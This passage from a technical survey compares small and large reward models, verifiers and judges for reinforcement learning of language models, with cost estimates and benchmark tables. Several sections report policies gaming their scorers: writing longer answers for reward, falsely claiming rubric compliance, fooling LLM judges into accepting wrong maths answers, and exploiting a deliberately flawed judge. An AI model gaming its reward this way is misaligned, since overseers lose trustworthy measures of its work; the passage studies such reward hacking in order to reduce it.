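The smaller 7B verifier uses a twelfth of the GPU time, but if the rest of the step still takes 45 seconds, the step shortens only from 225 to 165 seconds. Training would then be 1.36 times as fast as with the larger verifier, and seven of the eight GPUs would be free. If the team instead ran a copy of the 7B verifier on each GPU and split the work evenly, scoring would take 15 seconds and training would be 3.75 times as fast as with the larger verifier.

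The results below are for policies that all started from the same 8B model, Tulu 3 SFT. The untuned 7B verifier is the model Peng and colleagues fine-tuned to make IF-Verifier-7B.

| Verifier used in training | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | SysBench | FollowBench | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 68.4% | 40.3% | 33.2% | 62.0% | 63.0% |
| Untuned 7B | 77.1% | 49.0% | 42.7% | 62.0% | 72.0% |
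| IF-Verifier-7B | 80.0% | 52.7% | 49.5% | 68.8% | 70.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 84.5% | 54.0% | 54.7% | 68.6% | 72.0% |

Peng and colleagues call the 7B verifier's results comparable to QwQ-32B's, which is true of three of the tests, but on IFEval and SysBench the policy kept only about three quarters of the improvement. The distilled verifier still gave better results than Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much larger model that doesn't reason at length. With that model as the verifier, the policy scored 76.9% on IFEval and 48.5% on Multi-IF.

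The evaluation was mostly independent of the reward. Programs check the requirements in IFEval, and GPT-4o, which was not used in the reward, judged the benchmarks that needed a judge. However, Peng and colleagues used IFEval to choose the best checkpoint of each policy, so the IFEval scores are probably a little too high.

Code remains useful alongside the model. When QwQ-32B checked every requirement, including length and keywords, the IFEval score fell from 84.5% to 81.7%. Checking with code alone lowered it to 74.7%, since about 78% of the requirements in the training data need a language model to check them.

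Distillation takes GPU time upfront. If each of the 130,000 judgements took QwQ-32B as long as scoring a rollout, producing them used about 100 GPU-hours. The 7B verifier saves 2.58 GPU-seconds per rollout, so it would need about 142,000 rollouts, or 277 steps, to recover that time, not counting the time spent fine-tuning the verifier. Peng and colleagues usually found their best checkpoints within 200 steps. For a single run of that length, distillation may not save any GPU time overall, although it does let a team train without eight GPUs for the judge. It saves GPU time when several runs use the same verifier.

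### Inferring the prompt from the answer

FLIP needs no references, rubrics or labels. Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, a different team from the one behind ProbeRM, start from the idea that a good, detailed answer shows what the question was. A small language model reads only the answer and writes the instruction that most likely produced it. The reward is the overlap between the words of that guess and the words of the real instruction:

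reward = 2 × shared words / (words in the guess + words in the instruction)

This is the F1 score, computed after removing punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". Suppose the instruction is "List three causes of the French Revolution" and the answer is a general history. The model's guess might be "Give an overview of the French Revolution, focusing on its causes". After the removals, the instruction has six words, the guess has nine and they share four, so the reward is 2 × 4 / (6 + 9), or 0.53. An answer that listed three causes might lead to a nearly identical guess and a reward above 0.9.

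The method works best at detecting off-topic answers. On the RewardBench 2 section that tests this, 13 small models using FLIP picked the best of four answers 59.6% of the time on average, compared with 27.3% for the best direct-judging method. They scored only 27.9% on factual accuracy, 27.2% on mathematics and 23.3% on precise instructions, where picking at random would give 25%. A factual error can leave most of the words in the guessed instruction unchanged. Wang and colleagues give the example of an answer that names the panda as the animal that symbolises the US, which leads to a guessed instruction about China. If the guessed and actual instructions differ in only one word out of four, the reward is still 0.75.

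They then trained a 7B policy with GRPO on 12,000 real chat prompts. In each pair of runs, the same small Qwen3 model rated the answers directly in one run and scored them by FLIP in the other.

| Scorer | BBH | GPQA | IFEval | IFBench | Minerva Math | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 83.5 | 44.9 | 75.4 | 18.8 | 89.1 | 62.3 |
| 1.7B, direct rating | 85.5 | 42.9 | 78.0 | 19.5 | 91.8 | 63.5 |
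| 1.7B, FLIP | 85.8 | 43.1 | 81.3 | 20.5 | 92.3 | 64.6 |
| 4B, direct rating | 86.1 | 44.6 | 78.2 | 19.6 | 91.8 | 64.1 |
| 4B, FLIP | 86.3 | 46.4 | 78.6 | 20.1 | 93.0 | 64.9 |

FLIP did better on all five benchmarks at both sizes, though six of the ten differences are half a point or less. All five benchmarks have answers or requirements that can be checked objectively, so the evaluation is independent of the reward. Some of the improvement may have little to do with either scorer's judgement. In the RewardBench 2 test, the 1.7B model picked the best mathematics answer 30.2% of the time with both methods, barely above chance, yet both policies improved by about 3 points on Minerva Math.

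An obvious way to cheat FLIP is to repeat the prompt in the answer. Wang and colleagues checked answers to IFBench and found that full copies of the prompt fell from 5.3% to 2.3% of answers after training with FLIP, while paraphrases stayed at about 35%. The policy may not have learned the trick in this run, so a team using FLIP should still check for copying.

FLIP saves little time compared with a direct rating by the same model. It leaves the prompt out of the input, but the model still has to generate text, so a probe on a model of the same size should be faster. Small trained reward models are also much more accurate. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B scores 58.0% on the factual part of RewardBench 2 and 71.6% on mathematics, compared with 28.4% and 26.3% for FLIP with Qwen3-0.6B, although the scoring rules differ slightly. Wang and colleagues recommend a trained reward model where one suits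 the task, and FLIP where there are no preference data. They warn against using FLIP on harmful requests, because a good refusal may reveal little about the request and score poorly, while an answer that complies in detail scores well.

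## Whether a larger reward model trains a better policy

The text-to-SQL graph scorer and the 1.7B science probe did about as well as scorers that need much more compute, but each had a narrow task. A reward model for general chat has to score almost anything the policy might produce, so a larger one may be worth the extra compute. In the earlier eight-GPU example, replacing an 8B scalar model with a 70B one lengthens each step from 270 to 350 seconds. To justify the longer steps, the 70B model has to produce a better policy or reach the same quality in at least 23% fewer steps.

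### A large model in place of human judges

By 2022, researchers had often seen answers get worse when they optimised a policy against a learned reward model for too long. Few had measured the effect carefully, because that takes a great many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its score as the true quality of an answer.

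The team used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then trained a 1.2B policy by PPO against each smaller model, using the gold model only to track quality. The gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

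One of their examples shows what the decline can look like when a reward model picks the best of many ready-made answers, with no training involved. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a 12-million-parameter reward model picked "A sponge" out of 10 answers, but out of 100 it picked one about a tornado full of sharp debris. The small model scored the tornado answer 0.90 and the sponge 0.23, while the gold model scored them −0.34 and 0.48.

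### The formula and its peak

For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that this formula fits the gold score:

gain in gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting policy. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps and can serve as a measure of how far training has gone.

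The coefficient α is the gain at a distance of 1, where the logarithm is zero. Gao and colleagues link it to noise in the reward model's scores. If some answers score well by luck, part of the optimisation goes into selecting lucky answers, and true quality rises by less than the score.

The coefficient β determines how quickly the gains shrink and turn into losses. Gao and colleagues attribute β mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

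Setting the slope of the curve to zero gives the position and height of the peak:

distance at the peak = e^(α/β − 1)

gain at the peak = β × distance at the peak

In the experiments, α was nearly the same for every size of reward model, while β fell smoothly as size increased. On a graph of quality against distance, the curves therefore start close together. The smallest model's curve peaks first, and each larger model's curve peaks higher and at a greater distance. The table uses made-up values of β, with α set to 1, to show the size of the effect.

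| β | Distance at peak | KL divergence at peak | Gain at peak | Gain at distance 2 | Gain at distance 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (smaller model) | 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.36 | 1.31 | −1.51 |
| 0.40 | 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 | 1.45 | 0.79 |
| 0.35 (larger model) | 6.4 | 41 | 2.24 | 1.51 | 1.94 |

At a distance of 2, the policy trained with the smaller model gains only 0.2 points less than the one trained with the larger model. At a distance of 10, it is worse than before training, while the larger model's policy still has most of its improvement. Two reward models can therefore look equally good after a short run even if their results would differ greatly after a long one. The formula fails very close to the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

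With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons to train on, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more data also improved the gold score and reduced overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs would be equally robust, regardless of their size or amount of training data, and found weak evidence for this.

A larger policy did not need a larger reward model. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, though the larger policy gained less. A KL penalty had about the same effect on true quality as stopping training early.

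### Repeating the experiment and retraining the reward model

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced the general pattern with open models. Their reward models had 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and a 7B model judged responses in place of humans. They flipped a quarter of the preference labels because human annotators often disagree at about that rate. Larger reward models still led to better final policies. But the policy improved more slowly with the 1.3B reward model, so they trained it for 6,000 steps instead of 3,000. A larger reward model can therefore require more training steps as well as more time per step.

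A team can collect new labels on the policy's latest answers and retrain its reward model instead of using a larger one. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that splitting the same distance into k rounds, with a retrained reward model in each, adds β × d × log k to the gain. For the smaller model in the table, four rounds would turn the loss of 1.51 at distance 10 into a gain of 5.42. This assumes α and β stay the same in every round.

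Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410M-parameter policy and reward models of 70M and 160M parameters. In each round, a 7B reward model provided new labels for 1,000 instructions. Overoptimisation decreased each round but remained after the fourth, and most methods gained little after the third. Training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds so far worked much better than the alternatives. Retraining can therefore make up for some of a small reward model's weakness, but it requires new labels each round.

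### Larger reward models in full-size training

The 2022 study used reward models that were small by current standards, and it measured quality with another reward model. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained reward models of 9 and 32 billion parameters on essentially the same data, used each to train a 9B policy, and tested the policies on ordinary benchmarks. In the table, reasoning is the average of two mathematics benchmarks, a science benchmark and a coding benchmark. MMLU is a broad test of knowledge.

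| Training method and rollouts per prompt | Reasoning, 9B reward model | Reasoning, 32B reward model | MMLU, 9B reward model | MMLU, 32B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 45.6 | 45.6 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| PPO, 4 rollouts | 47.6 | 49.2 | 71.0 | 70.4 |
| GRPO, 4 rollouts | 47.4 | 49.1 | 70.3 | 72.0 |
| PPO, 16 rollouts | 48.5 | 49.6 | 71.1 | 69.4 |
| GRPO, 16 rollouts | 48.3 | 49.5 | 72.2 | 71.4 |

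The 32B reward model improved reasoning more than the 9B model in all four comparisons, by 1.1 to 1.7 points. The 9B model produced 53% to 73% of the larger model's improvement.

The 32B reward model also made better use of compute. With 4 rollouts per prompt, it trained a better reasoner than the 9B model did with 16. Scoring 4 rollouts with 32 billion parameters takes slightly less arithmetic than scoring 16 with 9 billion, and the policy generates only a quarter as much text. However, the larger model needs more memory, with weights that take 64 GB instead of 18 GB.

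On MMLU, the larger reward model did worse in three of four comparisons. On AlignBench, which tests chat quality in Chinese, the smaller one did clearly better. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger model fitted noise in the human preference data. The AlignBench result weakens the case for a larger reward model, because chat quality usually needs a learned scorer, while rules or unit tests can often score mathematics and code.

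In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia trained reward models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters on 82,000 preference pairs and used each to train a 7B policy with GRPO. Reward-model accuracy on RewardBench rose with size, from 92.0% to 95.2%. The 72B reward model also trained the best policy on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark judged by a language model, when scores were adjusted for style. That policy scored about 3 points higher on AIME 2025 than the policy trained with the 7B reward model, and their coding results differed by less than 1 point.

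The policy trained with the 7B reward model lost much more when the score was adjusted for style, because it had raised its reward by writing longer answers, as its training curves showed. With the 72B model, answer length stayed much more stable. Wang and colleagues also found that larger reward models coped better with answers unlike their training data. Even so, they took the prompts for this stage from the reward model's own dataset, because unfamiliar prompts often made training unstable or caused it to collapse.

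Changing the training method allowed longer training with the 7B reward model. The table shows the best checkpoint from each run before the run collapsed.

| Method with the 7B reward model | Training steps | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, adjusted for style |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 |
| KL penalty, and averaging the loss within each answer first | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 |
| Both, and limiting rewards to between −1 and 1 | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 |

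The last 400 steps raised the ordinary score but lowered the adjusted one, so much of the apparent improvement was probably stylistic. With the 72B model, training was stable without any of these measures. The KL penalty also needs a reference model, which takes another 14 GB for a 7B policy, still far less than the 130 GB a team saves by choosing the 7B reward model over the 72B one.

### Differences between model families

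A more recent experiment with judges supports the claim that size gives some protection, but only within a model family. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) used GRPO to train small policies on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The judge was given each solution without the reference answer and asked whether the answer was correct. The reward came from how strongly it favored "Yes" over "No".

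The table shows results for a 0.5B policy that solved 33% of the test problems before training. AUC measures how well the judge ranks answers, as it did for the SQL scorers. The fooled fraction is 0 if the judge accepts wrong answers as often as it did at the start and 1 if it accepts every wrong answer.

| Judge | AUC at the start | Fooled fraction, steps 101–150 | Problems solved at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
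| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.74 | 0.98 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.84 | 0.82 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 0.37 | 33% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.76 | 0.83 | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 0.67 | 30% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.76 | 0.99 | 2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 21% |

Within every model family, the policy fooled the larger judge less than the smaller one. But it fooled OLMo-2-7B slightly more than Qwen2.5-3B, which has less than half as many parameters. Across families, a judge's AUC at the start was a better predictor of how much the policy fooled it than its size was.

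The larger judges harmed the policy less, but none clearly improved it. This may be partly because of the policy itself, since rewarding it for correct answers didn't produce a detectable gain either. A 1.5B policy did improve by 5.4 points when rewarded for correct answers, but by no more than about 4 points at any stage with any judge.

### Better data in a smaller model

Skywork-Reward-V2, the family of scalar models used in the quantisation tests, shows how much a small reward model can gain from newer data and a newer base model. The figures below come from *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

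| Reward model | Memory for weights at 16 bits | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 8 GB | 93.4 | 81.6 | 69.3 | 81.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 16 GB | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 83.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 54 GB | 94.3 | 70.0 | 66.5 | 76.9 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 140 GB | 93.9 | 72.2 | 65.8 | 77.3 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 140 GB | 95.1 | 73.8 | 70.2 | 79.7 |

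The 4B model has a higher average than the older 27B model and both 70B models. Wu and colleagues report that the V2 training set has 20 million annotations, about 240 times as many as the Nemotron-Cascade reward models were trained on. The base model also changed, so the improvement can't be attributed to the data alone.

Most of the 4B model's lead comes from RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can detect small content errors and disregard differences in style. Style was the weakness of Nvidia's 7B reward model, so training data may correct some of the same weaknesses that a larger model does. Within the V2 family, the 8B model still outperforms the 4B model.

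These figures measure the reward models' accuracy, not the quality of the policies trained with them. Nvidia's team also found that a reward model with a low RewardBench score usually produced a poor policy, but the one with the highest score did not reliably produce the best policy.

### Accurate scores that teach slowly

The proof by Razin and colleagues that closely spaced scores slow training uses a quantity called reward variance: the variance of a reward model's scores over the answers the policy is likely to give to one prompt. Their theorem sets a minimum time for average quality to rise by a given amount:

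time ≥ constant / (average reward variance)^(1/3)

If the variance of the scores is eight times smaller, the minimum training time doubles. The minimum also depends on the size of the improvement, the KL penalty, the maximum answer length and the policy's network. High variance doesn't guarantee fast progress, because the theorem gives only a lower limit on the time and the scores could be wrong.

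The policy gradient raises or lowers the probability of each answer according to how far its score is from the average. If all the likely answers score nearly the same, the gradient is close to zero. Razin and colleagues proved that the gradient can't grow quickly from such a start, so training stays slow for some time.

Suppose a policy gives four answers to a prompt, each with a probability of 25%, and two reward models score them:

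| | A | B | C | D | Variance | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.13 | – |
| Compressed scorer | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.0005 | 6 of 6 |
| Spread-out scorer | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.085 | 5 of 6 |

The policy computes its probabilities from one number per answer, called a logit. The raw policy gradient changes each logit by

change in logit = learning rate × probability × (score − average score)

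With a learning rate of 1, one update raises A's logit by 0.25 × 0.03 = 0.0075 under the compressed scorer and by 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 under the spread-out scorer. GRPO first divides the score difference by the group's standard deviation, which is 0.022 for the compressed scorer and 0.29 for the spread-out one. The next table gives the approximate gain in average true quality from one update.

| Scorer | Raw policy gradient | GRPO |
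|---|---|---|
| Compressed, every pair right | 0.002 | 0.089 |
| Spread-out, one pair wrong | 0.024 | 0.082 |

With the raw gradient, the less accurate scorer improves the policy 12 times as fast as the more accurate one, but with GRPO it is slightly slower. In this example, the gain from the raw gradient is proportional to the covariance between score and quality, which shrinks when the scores are scaled down. The gain from GRPO is proportional to the correlation between score and quality, which stays the same when the scores are scaled down.

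GRPO can't compensate for every low-variance scorer, because it amplifies noise along with real differences and can't separate identical scores. Late in one training run described in *OPD Before RL* (2026), the rubric judge gave full marks to all eight answers in 41.2% of groups. The policy had increasingly learned to claim that its answers met the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation the rubric required.

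### Reward variance in experiments

Razin and colleagues built five reward models from the same 2.8B language model, changing only the share of training prompts paired with the policy's own answers. The other pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. A larger reward model supplied the true scores, and they also trained policies directly on those scores and on a compressed version of them. The table shows three of the five reward models.

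| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on dataset answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained half on the policy's answers | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on dataset answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

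After one pass through the training prompts, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward. Accuracy on dataset answers had a correlation of −0.51 with that gain, partly because the artificial compressed reward was perfectly accurate but raised true reward slowly. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. In the first couple of passes, training on one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training on the true reward.

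That advantage disappeared in longer training, when overoptimisation set in. Reward models that were accurate on dataset answers but not on the policy's own answers trained policies poorly and tended to cause overoptimisation, even though a benchmark made of other models' answers would have ranked them highly.

Razin and colleagues also found, in a second set of experiments that trained several policies with four public reward models, that the best reward model depended on the policy. The least accurate of the four had the highest variance for every policy. It produced the largest gains in its own scores, but not in true quality.

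In the first set of experiments, training the reward model on the policy's own answers doubled the reward variance and raised accuracy on those answers by 7 points without making the model larger.

### Several small models instead of one large one

Five 7B reward models take about as much memory, and as much arithmetic per answer, as one 35B model. Coste and colleagues tested such ensembles. They trained five copies of a reward model on the same data, with different random starting values for the output layer and a different order of examples. They combined the five scores in three ways:

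- mean: the average score
- worst case: the lowest score
- uncertainty-weighted: the average score − λ × the variance of the scores

Suppose one answer gets scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6 from five reward models, and another gets 1.8 from all five. The first answer has the higher mean, 2 against 1.8, so a policy trained on the mean learns to exploit the one model that scores it too high. Worst-case scoring and uncertainty weighting both rank the second answer higher. The worst-case scores are 1 and 1.8, and the uncertainty-weighted scores, with λ at 0.5, are 0 and 1.8.

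In PPO training, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scores reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 removed it with no notable loss of quality. With a single reward model and noisy labels, the penalty had to be 20 times larger, which considerably limited the policy's improvement. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles helped at every reward-model size they tested, including 1.3B, so ensembling can be combined with a larger reward model.

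They did not compare an ensemble with a single model of the same total size, so it is unclear which makes better use of a fixed amount of memory. An ensemble is practical because a team can build it by fine-tuning copies of a model it already has. But the copies share pretraining and preference data, so they may all overrate the same bad answers, and none of the three formulas would detect this shared error.

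### Beam and its reward model

Overoptimisation remains a problem for current models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes training a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion parameters, of which it uses 23 billion per token. For open-ended conversation, a generative judge compared each of the policy's answers with an anchor, a fixed answer from another model. The judge assessed nine qualities, such as correctness, focus and tone, and chose one of five levels from strongly worse to strongly better.

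In Reflection AI's first version of this method, quality peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the judge. With stronger judges and better anchor answers, quality levelled off early instead. It rose throughout training only after the team also blocked specific exploits. Two additional graders lowered the reward for needless follow-up questions and other unnecessary content, and for asking for clarification instead of answering. A length penalty offset the judge's bias toward long answers.

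A stronger judge was therefore not enough by itself. The report doesn't isolate the effect of judge size, because several things changed between versions.

The spread of scores mattered here too. When the judge scored answers one at a time, without an anchor, the scores in a group covered only about a quarter of the available range. Reflection AI also found that the reward rises at a rate proportional to its standard deviation within groups. With one constant fitted to a single run, this rule predicted the reward gains in 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. However, the rule predicts the judge's score, which also rises when the policy exploits the judge.

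Reflection AI collected new human ratings on 200 to 300 prompts every two weeks to detect exploitation. At the end, its automated comparison predicted that Beam would beat a rival model, GLM-5.2, 56.5% of the time, and human raters preferred Beam 56.3% of the time.

### When a smaller reward model should be enough

Reward-model size matters least when training stops before the policy has moved far from its starting point. A team can check whether a run is stopping early enough by scoring a sample of answers from each checkpoint with a larger model. If the larger model's scores are still rising when the run is due to end, training against the smaller model is probably still improving the policy. In the earlier example, twenty checks of 1,024 answers each with a 70B scalar model would take about 4 GPU-hours, compared with about 200 for scoring every rollout in 1,000 steps. A few human ratings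 are still useful, since both reward models may share a weakness.

Whether a run is short enough depends on the judge as well as the number of steps. In Wang's experiments, the 0.5B policy took about 19 steps to half fool the 1.5B Qwen judge and about 192 to half fool the 7B one. It also depends on whether the policy happens to find a weakness. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes a judge with a deliberate flaw. One policy began to exploit the flaw around step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 flawed answers. Another policy, which had not been primed to write such answers, produced only 5 in 76,800 attempts and never exploited the flaw.

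The prompts and answers should also resemble the reward model's training data. To test this, the team can ask people or a larger model to label pairs of the current policy's answers, then compare the small model's accuracy on those pairs with its accuracy on pairs held out from its training data. If accuracy is much lower on the policy's answers, retraining the small model on the new labels is a cheaper first remedy than switching to a larger one.

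Finally, within each group, the small model should score good answers higher than bad ones by much more than rounding or harmless rewording changes the scores. Its scores should also correlate with a larger model's scores for the same group. The team should repeat these checks during training, because the scores can bunch together later, as the 8B probe's did in the science experiments.

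## Sending only uncertain cases to a larger judge

A small reward model may score most answers well and a minority badly. A team can then score every rollout with the small model and send only the uncertain cases to a larger judge. This requires the small model to estimate the uncertainty of each score. A similar setup runs fixed rules first, but sends every answer the rules reject to a verifier model.

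### Expected cost per rollout

Let c be the cost of scoring one rollout with the cheap scorer, C the cost of scoring it with the judge, and p the share of rollouts passed on. For N rollouts, the cheap scorer costs Nc and the judge costs pNC. Dividing by N gives

expected cost per rollout = c + pC

This is less than C, the cost of using the judge for everything, whenever p is below 1 − c/C.

In the earlier example with 1,024 rollouts, the 8B scalar model took 0.08 GPU-seconds per rollout and the 8B judge that writes 5,000 tokens took 1.76. If the scalar model scores every rollout and 20% also go to the judge, the expected time per rollout is 0.08 + 0.2 × 1.76 = 0.43 GPU-seconds, about a quarter of the time the judge takes. Scoring this way would save GPU time even if 90% of rollouts went to the judge.

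### When slow cases delay the batch

The formula counts GPU time, but the training program may have to wait longer than this figure suggests because a judge writes efficiently only in large batches. Fewer cases make each GPU's batch smaller, but the GPU still has to write 5,000 tokens one after another. The next table gives the scoring time on eight GPUs when scoring starts after generation ends.

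| Share sent to the judge | Time by the formula | Time allowing for smaller batches |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 123 s | 123 s |
| 20% | 55 s | 75 s |
| 5% | 22 s | 51 s |
| 1% | 12 s | 45 s |

Sending every case to the judge takes 225 seconds, so sending only 20% saves a lot of time. Reducing the share further to 1% saves only another 30 seconds, because almost every batch of this size would still contain at least one uncertain case, and a single judgement takes 33 seconds even when nothing else is using the GPU. The share would have to be below 0.07% for half of all batches to avoid the judge entirely.

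Scoring rollouts as they finish shortens the wait, but the last one may be uncertain and need a full judgement after generation ends.

### Turning advantages into comparisons

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that made TinyV, used this division of work in reinforcement learning in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. Their method has five steps.

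1. **Rewrite the advantage.** RLOO, the training method they use, compares each answer's score with the average score of the other answers to the same prompt. For a group of K answers, this equals the average difference between the answer and each of the others:

   advantage of answer i = sum over other answers j of (score i − score j) / (K − 1)

   Training therefore needs only the differences between pairs of answers.

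2. **Predict each difference.** An 8B model reads the prompt and two answers and outputs the difference in reward. The team trained it on 6,766 human preference pairs, each in both orders.

3. **Estimate the uncertainty.** A special output layer measures how unlike the training pairs the new pair is. It calculates

   uncertainty = √(1 + 10 × v)

   where v is the variance of the layer's prediction, which grows as the pair's activations move away from those seen in training. The model divides its predicted difference by this number, so unfamiliar pairs also get smaller differences.

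4. **Send uncertain pairs to the judge.** If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, compares the two answers. Its verdict becomes a difference of 2, −2 or, for a tie, 0.

5. **Merge the results.** The training program puts both kinds of difference into the formula from step 1.

The uncertainty in step 3 reflects how unfamiliar the answers are to the small model, not how close they are in quality. A stronger judge is more likely to help with answers unlike anything in the small model's training data. It can't do much about two familiar answers of similar quality, because people may disagree about which is better. Xu and colleagues use pairs of answers because a scalar model's scores have an arbitrary offset, which makes their uncertainty hard to define.

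Suppose the small model predicts these differences for answers A to D: A−B 0.4, A−C 0.8, A−D 1.0, B−C 0.4, B−D 0.6 and C−D 0.2. Only the comparison of A with D is uncertain, and the judge picks D, so the A−D difference changes from 1.0 to −2.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage from the small model alone | +0.73 | +0.20 | −0.33 | −0.60 |
| Advantage after one judge call | −0.27 | +0.20 | −0.33 | +0.40 |

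A single call to the larger judge, out of a possible six, moves D from last place to first. The judge's verdict counts for much more here than most of the small model's predictions, so a wrong verdict would also do more damage.

Comparing answers in pairs increases the compute needed. A group of K answers has (K − 1)/2 pairs per rollout. If the small model uses c compute per pair, the larger judge uses C, and a fraction p of pairs goes to the judge, the expected compute per rollout is (c + pC)(K − 1)/2. This is 1.5(c + pC) for groups of four and 3.5(c + pC) for groups of eight. Xu and colleagues also ran the small model on both orders of every pair, which doubles c.

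### Accuracy against random routing

Xu and colleagues tested whether the uncertainty estimate was useful by also sending the judge the same number of randomly chosen pairs and comparing the results.

| Benchmark | Pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
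| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RewardBench | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| RM-Bench | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

With just over 40% of pairs sent to the judge, uncertainty routing gained 86% of the possible improvement on RewardBench and 69% on RM-Bench.

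Uncertainty routing takes longer than random routing for the same number of calls, because uncertain pairs took the judge longer. On RewardBench, the small model alone needed 107 seconds, and judging every pair took 1,113. With 42.5% of pairs sent to the judge, c + pC gives 535 seconds, while random routing took 541 and uncertainty routing took 609. A team can therefore estimate the total time better by measuring C on the cases it expects to pass on.

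Uncertainty routing was still more accurate than random routing for the time it took. On RewardBench, it reached 89.2% in 245 seconds, while random routing took 361 seconds to reach 88.2%.

### Results in online training

Xu and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 19,456 prompts with four answers each. They evaluated the results on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, which measure win rates against a fixed opponent, and on MT-Bench, which gives a score out of 10. GPT models judged all three, so the evaluation didn't depend on DeepSeek-R1.

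| Reward used in training | Pairs sent to the judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 24.5% | 22.3% | 7.47 |
| Small model only | 0% | 28.1% | 25.4% | 7.65 |
| Uncertain pairs judged | 6.6% | 28.9% | 26.3% | 7.65 |
| Uncertain pairs judged | 9.0% | 28.9% | 26.3% | 7.63 |
| Uncertain pairs judged | 18.3% | 29.8% | 26.5% | 7.71 |
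| Random pairs judged | 6.4% | 26.5% | 25.7% | 7.71 |
| Random pairs judged | 9.3% | 27.7% | 25.1% | 7.41 |
| Random pairs judged | 17.5% | 28.5% | 26.0% | 7.45 |

Uncertainty routing beat random routing at all three thresholds on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, which is some evidence that it chose useful pairs to send to the judge. The gains over the small model alone were modest. The largest on Arena-Hard was 1.7 points, and each result there has a confidence interval of about 2 points either way. Xu and colleagues didn't train a policy with the judge scoring every pair, so it is unclear how much of the possible improvement uncertainty routing achieved.

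Xu and colleagues also report the number of judge calls but not the step time. Each batch had 1,536 pairs, of which about 92 to 276 went to the judge. The remote service accepted 200 requests a minute, so the largest batches of calls could delay a step. They suggest adjusting the threshold to stay within the limit. That would avoid the delay, but if uncertainty rose sharply, the judge would check a smaller share of the uncertain pairs just when the small model was least reliable.

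### One model with a fast and a slow mode

The two scorers can also be the same model. The fast-slow reward model that Wu and colleagues built from Qwen3 reads a prompt with two answers and names the better one, A or B, in its first token. If its confidence is too low, the program adds the word "tie", which makes the model write out its reasoning before giving a final verdict.

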